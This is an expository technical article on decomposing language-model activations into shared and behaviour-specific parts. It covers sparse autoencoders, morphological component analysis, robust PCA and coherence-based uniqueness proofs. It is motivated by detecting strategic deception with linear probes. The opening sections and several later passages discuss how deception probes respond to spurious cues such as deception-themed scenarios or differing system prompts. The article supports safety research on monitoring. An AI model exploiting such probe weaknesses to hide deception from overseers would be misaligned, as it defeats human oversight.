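# Decomposing neural network activations into shared and specific additive components

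## Activations, dictionaries and the problem of two unknowns

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the input. Researchers trying to explain these computations often treat the list as the sum of a part shared by many situations and a part specific to one. Decomposing the list means finding both parts when only their sum is known. Signal processing and statistics have methods for this kind of problem, most of them older than today's language models.

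Some researchers who work on detecting deception want such a split. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A linear probe can be used to look for it. This is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and flags deception when the sum passes a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built such probes for a large open model. According to Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, these probes respond partly to scenarios about deception, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, list such scenarios, along with negation and writing style, among the false cues that probes have picked up.

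A model's activations when it summarises a novel about a swindler may well have something in common with its activations when it deceives a reader, and we would like to subtract whatever the two cases share. Suppose the activations are $s + r$ in the reading case and $s + d$ in the deceiving case, where $s$ stands for the concept of deception, $r$ for whatever goes with reading about it and $d$ for whatever goes with doing it. Subtracting the first from the second removes $s$ but leaves $d - r$. We can't recover $d$ alone, because we have two measurements and three unknowns.

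### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model the positions are tokens (words or pieces of words), so a reply of fifty tokens has fifty activations at each layer. Researchers have to choose which activations to study. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Al Zami and colleagues also use a middle layer, but average the activations over all tokens of a reply to get one vector for the whole reply. Below, $x$ is an activation and $D$ is the number of its entries.

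A single entry of $x$ tends to respond to several unrelated things, so most work looks for concepts in directions, which are fixed patterns across all the entries. This approach assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two core claims of the hypothesis: concepts combine by adding their vectors, and the intensity of a concept corresponds to the length of its vector. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first claim with an image model. The activation for a picture of an elephant plus the activation for a picture of a pink ball is close to the activation for a picture that contains both. Similarly, subtracting the activation for "ball" from the one for "pink ball" leaves approximately a direction for "pink".

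It is unsettled whether the hypothesis holds for all concepts (the strong version) or only some (the weak version). Sharkey and colleagues cite work that refutes the strong version for some models. An additive split of an activation can therefore be wrong whatever method is used, if the network does not represent the concept additively.

Plain addition also loses information about what belongs to what. In an example from Klindt and colleagues, the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum for a blue triangle with a red square as for a blue square with a red triangle. Similarly, the sum of vectors for "user", "assistant" and "deceive" would be the same whether the user or the assistant is deceiving. If a network does keep track of whether it is the one deceiving, its activation must contain something beyond those three vectors, and a behaviour-specific component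 would have to capture roughly that extra part.

A space with $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ directions that are all perpendicular to each other. It has room for many more that are nearly so, and according to the superposition hypothesis networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The price is interference. Take a plane, so that $D = 2$, and put three concepts in it as vectors of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart:

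$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}), \quad a_3 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$$

An activation equal to $a_1$ contains only the first concept, but its inner products with $a_2$ and $a_3$ are both $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so a probe along either of those directions returns a nonzero value. Three such directions in a plane are an extreme case, and in thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller. Overlapping directions are workable as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

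### Dictionaries and sparse codes

A dictionary is a set of direction vectors from which one builds a signal by weighted addition, and each vector in it is an atom. (Papers on language models mostly write "feature" or "latent" where signal processing has "atom".) With atoms $a_1, \dots, a_F$ and weights $z_1, \dots, z_F$, the dictionary gives

$$x \approx z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_F a_F$$

The list of weights $z$ is the code of $x$. Superposition requires dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, so the code is not unique. The three atoms in the plane add up to zero, so for any number $t$ the code $(1+t,\ t,\ t)$ gives the same vector as $(1, 0, 0)$. Choosing among these codes requires a criterion other than accuracy.

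The usual choice is sparsity. A sparse code has weights that are nearly all zero, and two measures of sparsity are common. The $\ell_0$ count (often called a norm, though strictly it is not one) is the number of nonzero weights. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the plane, the code $(1,0,0)$ has an $\ell_0$ count of 1 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 1. For $t = 1$ the code is $(2,1,1)$, with a count of 3 and a norm of 4, and for $t = -1$ it is $(0,-1,-1)$, with a count of 2 and a norm of 2. Both measures are smallest for $(1,0,0)$, the code in which only the first concept is active.

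The $\ell_0$ count is closer to what one means by "few concepts at once", but finding the code with the smallest count is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact search over a large dictionary. The $\ell_1$ norm is the standard substitute. One looks for the code that minimises

$$\lVert x - (z_1 a_1 + \dots + z_F a_F) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy one will give up for sparsity. For a fixed dictionary this is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

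The $\ell_1$ norm penalises large weights as well as numerous ones, so it shrinks the weights. Suppose $x = 3a$ for a single atom $a$ of length one. The weight $z$ that minimises $(3 - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $3 - \lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 1$ this is 2.5, and the missing $0.5a$ ends up in the residual, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. So in practice a split into two components also has a third piece, the residual, which can contain part of a concept.

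For language models nobody has a list of the right atoms, so the dictionary too has to come from the data. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sparse codes over a dictionary which it learns at the same time. It has two parts. The encoder computes the weights from the activation:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

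Here $e_i$ is a learned vector, $c_i$ a learned number, and ReLU the function that replaces negative values with zero, so that an atom is either off or contributes in one direction only. The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x} = b + z_1 a_1 + \dots + z_F a_F$, where $b$ is a learned constant vector. In the version that Templeton and colleagues use, training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

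$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert a_i \rVert_2$$

The second term is the $\ell_1$ penalty, with each weight multiplied by the length of its atom. Without that factor, training could drive the penalty towards zero by shrinking every weight and lengthening every atom to compensate, without changing the reconstruction. Fixing all atoms at length one also prevents this, and Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that the two versions have the same solutions up to scaling.

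The encoder produces a code in a single pass, whereas the minimisation above would need a separate search for every activation. However, Klindt and colleagues point to proofs that an encoder this simple cannot always find the best code. People accept this limitation because the dictionaries are so large. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35 per cent in the residual.

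An SAE writes an activation as a sum of hundreds of terms, but it doesn't separate them into shared and specific components. One can sort the atoms into two groups, add up the terms in each and call the results shared and specific, but the loss is the same for every grouping. The atoms may also differ from one training run to the next.

### One known, two unknowns

Call a group of inputs with a common label a condition. The label may name a task, a behaviour or even the model that produced the activations. The shared component $x_1$ is the part of an activation that an analyst attributes to all the conditions under comparison, and the specific component $x_2$ is the part attributed to one of them. If there is no residual, then

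$$x = x_1 + x_2$$

The left side is known and both terms on the right are unknown. For any vector $v$ whatever,

$$(x_1 + v) + (x_2 - v) = x$$

so if one pair fits the activation, the pair $x_1 + v,\ x_2 - v$ fits it exactly as well. Take $x = (3, 1)$. One split is $(3,0) + (0,1)$. With $v = (-1, 2)$ it becomes $(2,2) + (1,-1)$, and with $v = (-2, 2)$ it becomes $(1,2) + (2,-1)$. With $v = (0,1)$ everything is shared and the specific component is zero.

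More data does not help by itself. A thousand activations give a thousand known vectors but add two thousand unknown ones, and $v$ can be different for each activation. A perfect reconstruction is not evidence for a split, since every one of these pairs reconstructs $x$ perfectly. Running the later layers of the network unmodified does not help either, because they receive $x$ and produce the same output however $x$ is divided.

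Every method for finding the two components therefore adds an assumption meant to rule out all pairs but one. A split is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions fix it, apart from harmless changes such as the order and sign of the atoms. Identifiability doesn't show that the network meets those assumptions. Dorrell raises the same doubt about SAEs, asking whether a strange pattern in the atoms reflects the network or a distortion introduced by the SAE. Current methods use three kinds of assumption, which can give three different answers for the activation $(3,1)$.

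The first kind gives each component its own dictionary. Suppose the shared component must be a multiple of $(1,0)$ and the specific one a multiple of $(0,1)$. Any $v$ that respects both restrictions must be a multiple of both vectors, so $v$ is zero and the only split left is $(3,0) + (0,1)$. Choosing the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ instead would give $(2,2) + (1,-1)$, which is equally unique and exact. Realistic dictionaries may each have more atoms than there are dimensions. Each can then usually build any vector, so requiring a component to come from its own dictionary rules nothing out. The restriction has to come from requiring each component to use only a few atoms. Morphological component analysis, a method from signal processing, is based on this idea and takes each component to be sparse in its own dictionary but not in the other.

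Labelled conditions are the second source of assumptions. Suppose that $(2,2)$ is the activation when the model reads about deception and $(3,1)$ is the activation when it deceives. If the reading case contains only the shared component, and that component is the same vector in both cases, the specific component is $(1,-1)$. In practice, researchers compare averages over many inputs. Al Zami and colleagues wrote the same denial of knowledge into a model's reply after questions it can answer and after questions nobody can answer, then subtracted the mean activation of the second group from that of the first. The wording of the reply is identical in both groups, so its effect should cancel, but any other difference between the groups remains in the result. The questions differed enough in topic and form that a classifier given only the text can tell the groups apart 95 per cent of the time.

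The labels themselves can also be doubtful. Smith and colleagues argue that when a model lies in a fictional scene set up by its prompt, it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing the part of someone who does. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. If all the false answers in a dataset follow one kind of system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) and all the true answers follow another, a method that uses the labels "true" and "false" may detect only the difference between the prompts.

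The third kind relies on the order of the tokens and assumes that the two components behave differently over time. The topic of a passage might persist through a whole reply, while another part of the activation changes with each word. Suppose the activation at the next token is $(-1, 3)$, the shared component is the same at both tokens, and the specific component averages to zero. The shared component is then the mean of $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$, which is $(1,2)$, and the specific component is $(2,-1)$ at the first token and $(-2,1)$ at the second. This shared component is common to neighbouring tokens, but not necessarily to reading about deception and engaging in it. If a behaviour lasts for the whole reply, its contribution may not average to zero, so its mean would be included in the shared component along with the topic.

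## Morphological component analysis: each component sparse in its own dictionary

In morphological component analysis (MCA), the analyst supplies one dictionary for each component. The method then searches for the decomposition $x = x_1 + x_2$ that uses the fewest atoms in total.

The idea comes from work on one-dimensional signals such as sound. Donoho and Huo (2001), in *Uncertainty principles and ideal atomic decomposition*, considered signals made of spikes, which are nonzero at a single moment, and sinusoids, which are pure waves lasting the whole recording. Either type alone can build any signal, so there is generally no unique way to split a signal into the two. But if a signal is the sum of few enough spikes and sinusoids, no other combination of them is as sparse, and minimising the $\ell_1$ norm finds it. Kutyniok (2018), in *Data Separation by Sparse Representations*, traces the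 first mathematically precise results on recovering sparse codes by $\ell_1$ minimisation to this problem. She adds that Coifman, Wickerhauser and co-workers had separated parts of images in a similar way well before, though without proofs.

Starck, Elad and Donoho (2005) turned the idea into a practical method for photographs in *Image Decomposition via the Combination of Sparse Representations and a Variational Approach*. They wanted to separate texture, such as the weave of a cloth, from the "cartoon", image researchers' term for smooth regions that meet at sharp edges. Texture and cartoon can overlap at the same pixel, so dividing the picture into regions would not separate them.

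### When two components are morphologically different

Let $A_1$ be the matrix whose columns are the atoms of the first dictionary, and $A_2$ the same for the second. Two components are morphologically different, with respect to these dictionaries, if

$$\min \{ \lVert z \rVert_0 : A_1 z = x_1 \} \text{ is small and } \min \{ \lVert z \rVert_0 : A_2 z = x_1 \} \text{ is large,}$$

and if the same holds for $x_2$ with the dictionaries exchanged. So a few texture atoms must be enough to build the texture, and building it from cartoon atoms must take a great many. The second requirement is easy to overlook. If a cartoon dictionary can also build some textures cheaply, Starck and colleagues point out, it can't be used to separate them, however well it represents cartoons.

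A small example in 16 dimensions satisfies both requirements. The first dictionary is the Walsh basis, a set of 16 mutually perpendicular vectors whose entries are all $\pm\tfrac14$. One of them, the flat atom $w$, has $\tfrac14$ everywhere. The second dictionary consists of the 16 spikes, each with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. A Walsh atom has no zero entries, so building it from spikes takes all 16 spikes. A spike has an inner product of $\pm\tfrac14$ with every Walsh atom, so building it from Walsh atoms also takes all 16.

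Whether two vectors differ in this sense depends on the dictionaries as well as the vectors. A dictionary that contained both $w$ and the spike would represent either with one atom and would not help tell them apart. Starck and colleagues considered choosing a texture dictionary by the number of atoms needed to represent a family of textures relative to the number needed for a family of texture-free images. They instead picked from existing transforms, relying on the user's experience, and accepted that the choice may vary between images.

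### The objective

With the dictionaries fixed, the ideal version of MCA solves

$$\min_{z^{(1)},\, z^{(2)}} \lVert z^{(1)} \rVert_0 + \lVert z^{(2)} \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x = A_1 z^{(1)} + A_2 z^{(2)}$$

where $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$ are the codes of the two components. The components themselves are then $x_1 = A_1 z^{(1)}$ and $x_2 = A_2 z^{(2)}$. This is the sparse coding problem from the previous section with the two dictionaries placed side by side, and it is just as hard to solve exactly. The usual remedy is again to replace each count with an $\ell_1$ norm, a technique that Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, call basis pursuit.

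The signal $x = 8w + 3e$, where $e$ is the spike at the first position, has a first entry of 5 and fifteen other entries of 2. The code that uses one Walsh atom and one spike has an $\ell_0$ count of 2 and an $\ell_1$ norm of $8 + 3 = 11$. Using spikes alone gives a count of 16 and a norm of $5 + 15 \times 2 = 35$. With Walsh atoms alone, $w$ has weight 8.75 and the other fifteen atoms have weights of $\pm 0.75$, so the count is 16 and the norm is 20. All three codes reproduce $x$ exactly, but the mixed code has the lowest count and the lowest norm. Whether the sparsest code is the correct one depends on how sparse the components are and how much the dictionaries overlap, as the next section discusses.

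Real signals also contain material that is sparse in neither dictionary. One therefore drops the requirement of an exact sum and minimises

$$\lVert x - A_1 z^{(1)} - A_2 z^{(2)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \left( \lVert z^{(1)} \rVert_1 + \lVert z^{(2)} \rVert_1 \right)$$

which leaves a residual. Starck and colleagues treat the residual as noise, and the squared error suits noise that is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere. For an activation there is less reason to think that what remains is noise.

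### Synthesis and analysis

The formulas above define sparsity by what it takes to build a component. This is the synthesis form. The analysis form measures a component directly, by taking its inner products with all the atoms and asking for most of them to be near zero. In the exact case it reads

$$\min_{x_1,\, x_2} \lVert A_1^{T} x_1 \rVert_1 + \lVert A_2^{T} x_2 \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x = x_1 + x_2$$

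In this form, the unknowns are the components rather than their codes. Kutyniok states it for dictionaries in which a vector's inner products with the columns can serve as its weights, so that $A_1 A_1^T x_1 = x_1$ for every vector (Parseval frames). If both dictionaries are orthonormal bases, as in the 16-dimensional example, each component has only one code in its dictionary, so the two forms coincide. Aubel, Studer and colleagues (2012) note in *Sparse Signal Separation in Redundant Dictionaries* that the forms also coincide for any square, invertible dictionary if the analysis uses its inverse.

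The synthesis and analysis forms can differ when the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. For example, scaling the three atoms in the plane from the previous section by $\sqrt{2/3}$ makes them a Parseval frame. If the component equals the first scaled atom, its code in the synthesis form is $(1, 0, 0)$, which is as sparse as possible. The analysis form uses its inner products with the three atoms, which are $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$. These also rebuild the component exactly, but none of them is zero and their $\ell_1$ norm is $\tfrac43$ instead of 1. No nonzero vector in the plane is perpendicular to two of these atoms, so every nonzero component has at least two nonzero inner products.

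Kutyniok justifies this by arguing that if we only want the two components, it doesn't matter which of the infinitely many codes represents each of them, and that fixing the choice in advance avoids numerical instability. The inner products are the code with the smallest sum of squares. The analysis form is also more practical for large dictionaries, because their codes are far longer than the signal. Aubel and colleagues give a general formulation that covers both forms and mixtures of them, and they used the analysis form to remove a fingerprint from a 512 by 512 pixel cartoon image. SAEs are closer to the synthesis form, because they penalize the code from which the decoder builds the activation.

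### The algorithm

Starck and colleagues solve the problem by improving one component at a time while holding the other fixed. Leaving out an optional correction for smoothness, the procedure is:

1. Set $x_1$ and $x_2$ to zero and choose a high threshold $\delta$.
2. Compute the residual $r = x - x_1 - x_2$. Add $x_1$ back to it, compute the weights of $x_1 + r$ in the first dictionary, set the small ones to zero, and rebuild $x_1$ from those that are left.
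3. Recompute the residual and update $x_2$ in the same way with the second dictionary.
4. Lower $\delta$ and go back to step 2, stopping when $\delta$ reaches a chosen minimum.

Hard thresholding keeps every weight larger than $\delta$ in absolute value unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Soft thresholding also moves the surviving weights towards zero by $\delta$, which corresponds to using the $\ell_1$ norm as the penalty. For orthonormal bases and a fixed threshold, repeating steps 2 and 3 with soft thresholding converges to the minimum of the penalised objective with $\lambda = 2\delta$. For redundant dictionaries, Starck and colleagues use the same steps as an approximation.

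We can apply the steps to $x = 8w + 3e$ with a hard threshold of 2.5, starting with the Walsh basis. The weight of $x$ on $w$ is $8 + 3 \times \tfrac14 = 8.75$, because the spike $e$ has an inner product of $\tfrac14$ with $w$. The other fifteen Walsh weights are $\pm 0.75$ and fall below the threshold, so the first estimate of the Walsh component is $8.75w$. Subtracting it from $x$ leaves $5 - 8.75/4 = 2.8125$ at the first position and $-0.1875$ at the others. Only the first value exceeds the threshold, so the spike component is $2.8125e$.

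Both estimates are wrong, but subtracting the estimated spike now removes most of the spike's contribution to the Walsh weight. On the second pass, the weight on $w$ is $8 + (3 - 2.8125)/4$, or about 8.047, and the spike estimate is about 2.988.

| Pass | Weight on $w$ (true value 8) | Weight on $e$ (true value 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7500 | 2.8125 |
| 2 | 8.0469 | 2.9883 |
| 3 | 8.0029 | 2.9993 |

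An error in one weight causes an error a quarter as large in the other, with the opposite sign. Each full pass includes two such steps, so it shrinks the errors 16-fold. Stopping after the first pass would amount to extracting one component and calling the remainder the other. Similarly, Starck and colleagues describe an earlier image compression algorithm that extracts the cartoon first and treats the rest as texture.

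The threshold has to start high. If it starts at 0.5, all 16 Walsh weights survive the first step and the Walsh component equals $x$, which leaves nothing for the spikes, and later passes change nothing. If we start with the spikes instead, at a threshold of 1.5, all 16 entries survive and the spike component equals $x$. Both results reconstruct the signal perfectly. With a threshold of 4, the algorithm finds $8.75w$ and no spike, but lowering the threshold to 2.5 then gives the passes in the table. When the threshold reaches 0.5, the leakage into the other Walsh atoms is far too small to survive.

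Soft thresholding at 2.5 converges to $6w$ and $1e$, which leaves $2w + 2e$ in the residual. The atoms are right, but the weights are too small and approach 8 and 3 only as the threshold approaches zero. Starck and colleagues suggest switching to hard thresholding towards the end for better results. With noisy data, lowering the threshold to zero would let the noise in, so they stop at three or four times the noise's standard deviation.

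### How it worked on images

To test the method against a known answer, Starck and colleagues added a texture to a natural scene and tried to separate the two. For the scene, they used a dictionary of curvelets, elongated atoms that efficiently represent edges along smooth curves. For the texture, they used the discrete cosine transform, whose atoms are waves of different frequencies. The algorithm converged in 10 to 20 iterations and recovered both parts rather well, with or without added noise.

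The researchers got better results by treating the lowest frequencies separately. Slow changes in brightness across the image are sparse in both dictionaries, so sparsity can't determine which component they belong to. The researchers subtracted these changes before running the algorithm and added them to the scene afterwards, because they expected them to belong there. That assignment may well be correct, but it is an assumption rather than a result of the method.

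They also separated a standard test photograph, for which no true split exists, and judged the result by eye. For a less subjective comparison, they measured how accurately different dictionaries reconstructed the photograph with the same number of coefficients. Over a limited range of coefficient counts, the two dictionaries together were more accurate than wavelets or cosines alone. (Wavelets are localised atoms of different sizes, suited to smooth signals with abrupt jumps.) This shows that the combined dictionary describes the image more compactly in that range, but a compact description can still put some content in the wrong component.

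### Fixed dictionaries, learned dictionaries and other priors

Many later methods keep the two-component sum but change what defines the components. The most similar ones use two fixed dictionaries. *A Panorama on Multiscale Geometric Representations, Intertwining Spatial, Directional and Frequency Selectivity* (2011) describes a synthesis version with wavelets for the cartoon and local cosines for the texture. *Clustered Sparsity and Separation of Cartoon and Texture* (2012) analyses images with curvelets and a Gabor system, a set of waves each confined to a small window. Fixed dictionaries have a known structure, which helps prove that a separation is accurate, and computers can apply them quickly.

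Other methods fix one dictionary and fit the other to the data. The texture dictionary is the natural one to fit because texture comes in so many forms. *Image Cartoon-Texture Decomposition Using Isotropic Patch Recurrence* (2018) represents the cartoon with wavelets and builds the texture system from patches that recur within the image. Textures often contain dense small edges, which are not sparse in wavelets, so the fixed dictionary still helps keep texture out of the cartoon. *Blind Source Separation Based on Sparsity* (Li, 2019), a student project, instead fits all the dictionaries, relearning them from image patches on every pass of an MCA-like algorithm, but it uses several different mixtures of the same images.

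A component can also be defined by a penalty instead of a dictionary. One such penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The sequence 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1 and the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, so penalising total variation favours flat regions with few jumps. Starck and colleagues added this penalty to their curvelet component to suppress spurious ripples near edges. *Convolutional Dictionary Learning via Local Processing* (2017) uses total variation alone for the cartoon and learns a dictionary of small movable patterns for the texture. The analyst must also choose how strong such penalties are. In *Cartoon-texture evolution for two-region image segmentation* (2022), the split is not unique and depends on the value of one parameter.

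Two components can share a dictionary if something else distinguishes them. In *Multi-band morpho-Spectral Component Analysis Deblending Tool (MuSCADeT)*, Joseph, Courbin and Starck (2016) separated overlapping galaxies in telescope images taken through several colour filters. They used the same wavelets for every component, but gave each component a fixed colour profile, the proportions in which it appears in the different filters. They estimated the profiles beforehand from bright pixels that seemed to belong to one kind of galaxy. Because only the profiles distinguish the components, the method needs images from more than one filter. In a simulation with four red and four blue objects, 100 iterations separated the colours without visible contamination.

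### Low-rank plus sparse: robust PCA

Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) separates a whole collection of signals at once. Put the signals in the rows of a matrix $M$ and look for a sum $M = L + S$. The matrix $L$ has low rank, which means that all its rows are combinations of a few vectors, and $S$ has few nonzero entries. In a video from a fixed camera, with one frame per row, $L$ would be the background and $S$ the people walking through it. As with MCA, one replaces the intractable problem with a convex one:

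$$\min_{L,\, S} \lVert L \rVert_* + \lambda \lVert S \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad M = L + S$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert L \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$. It stands in for the rank, as the $\ell_1$ norm does for the number of nonzero entries.

Some matrices satisfy both descriptions. A matrix with a single nonzero entry is sparse and has rank one, so it could go into either part. Candès, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, exclude such cases by assuming that $L$ is spread out and that the nonzero entries of $S$ lie at random positions. For an $n \times n$ matrix $L$ of rank $r$ with singular value decomposition $U \Sigma V^T$, being spread out means that every row of $U$ and of $V$ has a squared length of at most $\mu r / n$, and that no entry of $UV^T$ exceeds $\sqrt{\mu r}/n$ in absolute value, for some modest number $\mu$. They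 proved that with $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ the convex problem then recovers both matrices exactly, with high probability, if

$$\operatorname{rank}(L) \leq \frac{\rho_r\, n}{\mu (\log n)^2} \quad \text{and} \quad S \text{ has at most } \rho_s n^2 \text{ nonzero entries}$$

where $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$ are positive constants. The nonzero entries can be as large as one likes.

If each row of the activation matrix holds one input, $L$ would be shared in the sense that all inputs use the same few directions, though in different amounts. The assumption about $S$ is harder to justify, because $S$ is sparse in individual entries, whereas interpretability researchers mostly expect concepts to correspond to directions across many entries. Rotating the activation space does not change the rank of $L$, but it can turn a row of $S$ with one nonzero entry into a row with many.

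### From images to activations

MCA can decompose an activation $x$ just as it decomposes an image. Given two dictionaries, it returns two components and a residual. Unlike with a single photograph, researchers can collect as many activations as they like under conditions they choose. Alberti and Ammari (2015), in *Disjoint Sparsity for Signal Separation and Applications to Hybrid Inverse Problems*, study sums $h_i = f + g_i$ in which $f$ stays the same across measurements and $g_i$ changes. In their medical application, $f$ depends on the tissue and $g_i$ on how it is illuminated. They prove that enough measurements determine both parts up to a small error if the atoms active in the $g_i$ differ sufficiently. They assume that the dictionaries for $f$ and for the $g_i$ are known.

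Such dictionaries exist for images. Mathematicians knew that wavelets represent edges efficiently before anyone used them to remove texture. This knowledge depends on the arrangement of the pixels, because an edge or a wave is a pattern among neighbours. The entries of an activation have no such arrangement. Shuffling an image's pixels destroys its edges, but if we shuffle an activation's entries and the weights that read and write them to match, the network computes the same function. Total variation across the entries would be meaningless for the same reason. The tokens of a text have an order, so wavelets or sinusoids could describe how an activation changes from token to token, but they would separate slow changes from fast ones, which may not be the split we want.

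The alternative is to learn the dictionaries. Kutyniok points out that this requires separate training data for each component. This is feasible for images, since there are photographs of bare texture. But there may be no activation that contains the act of deceiving without the concept of deception, and we could recognise one only if we had already solved the decomposition problem. According to *A Dynamic Mode Decomposition Approach to Morphological Component Analysis* (2025), learned dictionaries often generalise poorly even for conventional signals.

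An SAE doesn't provide the dictionaries MCA needs. Researchers train it to represent all the activations in its training data sparsely, which would include those from reading about deception and those from deceiving. Its dictionary may therefore represent both components with few atoms, whereas MCA needs a dictionary that represents one with few atoms and the other only with many. Sorting the SAE's atoms into two dictionaries doesn't solve this by itself, because the SAE's loss is the same for every grouping.

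## When the split is unique if the dictionaries are known

The signal $8w + 3e$ from the previous section has a code with only two atoms, while the other two codes we compared it with use sixteen each. That comparison doesn't rule out another equally short code, perhaps with one or two atoms from each basis. Some theorems rule out all competing codes at once, but whether they apply depends on how many atoms are active and how much the atoms overlap.

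### Mutual coherence

Place the two dictionaries side by side in one matrix and scale every atom $a_i$ to length one. The mutual coherence is the largest overlap between two different atoms:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |a_i \cdot a_j|$$

It is 0 if all atoms are perpendicular and 1 if two of them coincide up to sign. The maximum covers pairs within one dictionary as well as pairs with one atom from each.

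In the 16-dimensional example, the only overlaps are the $\pm\tfrac14$ between spikes and Walsh atoms, so $\mu = \tfrac14$. No two orthonormal bases in 16 dimensions can have a smaller $\mu$. Kutyniok explains that the inner products between two orthonormal bases of a $D$-dimensional space form a $D \times D$ matrix whose squared entries add up to $D$, so at least one entry must be $1/\sqrt{D}$ or larger in absolute value.

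Donoho and Elad proved the best-known guarantee in 2003. If a signal has a code with $k$ active atoms and

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then every other code for the signal has more atoms and a larger $\ell_1$ norm. Minimising the $\ell_1$ norm therefore finds the sparsest code. For $\mu = \tfrac14$ the right-hand side is 2.5, so the guarantee covers two atoms, which is enough for $8w + 3e$. It holds whatever the weights are and whichever atoms are active.

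When the dictionaries are two orthonormal bases, a stronger condition is available:

$$k < \frac{\sqrt{2} - 0.5}{\mu} \approx \frac{0.914}{\mu}$$

This gives 3.66 in the example, so it covers three atoms. For small $\mu$ it allows nearly twice as many atoms as the general bound.

### Why a code with few atoms has no rival

Kutyniok proves the general bound using the null space of the combined dictionary, which is the set of weight vectors $h$ for which $\sum_j h_j a_j = 0$. Any two different codes for the same signal differ by a nonzero vector in this space.

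The dictionary has the null space property of order $k$ if, for every nonzero list of coefficients $h$ that it maps to zero and every set $S$ of at most $k$ atoms, the absolute weights of $h$ on $S$ add up to less than $\tfrac12 \lVert h \rVert_1$. Suppose this holds, and let $z$ be a code that uses only atoms in $S$. Any other code for the same activation is $z + h$ for some such $h$. Adding $h$ lowers the $\ell_1$ norm on $S$ by at most the total absolute weight of $h$ there. Outside $S$ the code $z$ is zero, so adding $h$ raises the norm by the total absolute weight of $h$ outside $S$. More than half of the absolute weight of $h$ is outside $S$, so $z + h$ has a larger $\ell_1$ norm than $z$.

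It remains to show that low coherence implies the property.

1. Take the inner product of $\sum_j h_j a_j = 0$ with one atom $a_i$. Since $a_i$ has length one, $h_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} h_j\, (a_i \cdot a_j)$.
2. No overlap exceeds $\mu$, so $|h_i| \leq \mu \left( \lVert h \rVert_1 - |h_i| \right)$. Rearranging gives $|h_i| \leq \frac{\mu}{1 + \mu} \lVert h \rVert_1$.
3. Any $k$ atoms therefore carry at most $\frac{k\mu}{1+\mu}$ of the total. This is less than one half exactly when $k < \frac12 (1 + \frac1\mu)$.

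So a code that satisfies the bound is the only code with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. It is also the only sparsest code, because any other code with as few atoms would satisfy the bound too, and two different codes cannot both be the only one with the smallest norm.

With $\mu = \tfrac14$, a single atom can carry at most one fifth of a cancelling list. Two atoms can carry at most two fifths, but three might carry three fifths, which is too much for the general argument to work. Step 2 is pessimistic because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that the signs always make the terms add rather than cancel.

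### Four spikes that equal four Walsh atoms

Sometimes the signs do conspire. Divide the 16 positions into four blocks of four. Four of the Walsh atoms are constant on each block, with these signs:

| Atom | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | + | + | + | + |
| $w_2$ | + | − | + | − |
| $w_3$ | + | + | − | − |
| $w_4$ | + | − | − | + |

All entries are $\pm\tfrac14$. In block 1 the four atoms add up to 1, and in the other blocks they cancel. Writing $e_1, \dots, e_4$ for the spikes at the first four positions, we get

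$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 = e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4$$

This vector could belong entirely to the Walsh component or entirely to the spike component, with four atoms and an $\ell_1$ norm of 4 either way. Assigning half of it to each component gives the same norm. If the four spikes have weight 1 and the four Walsh atoms have weight $-1$, their sum is zero and the spikes carry exactly half of the total absolute weight, so the null space property of order 4 fails. Since $\ell_1$ minimization always recovers a split with three atoms here, the bound for two orthonormal bases can't be improved in this example.

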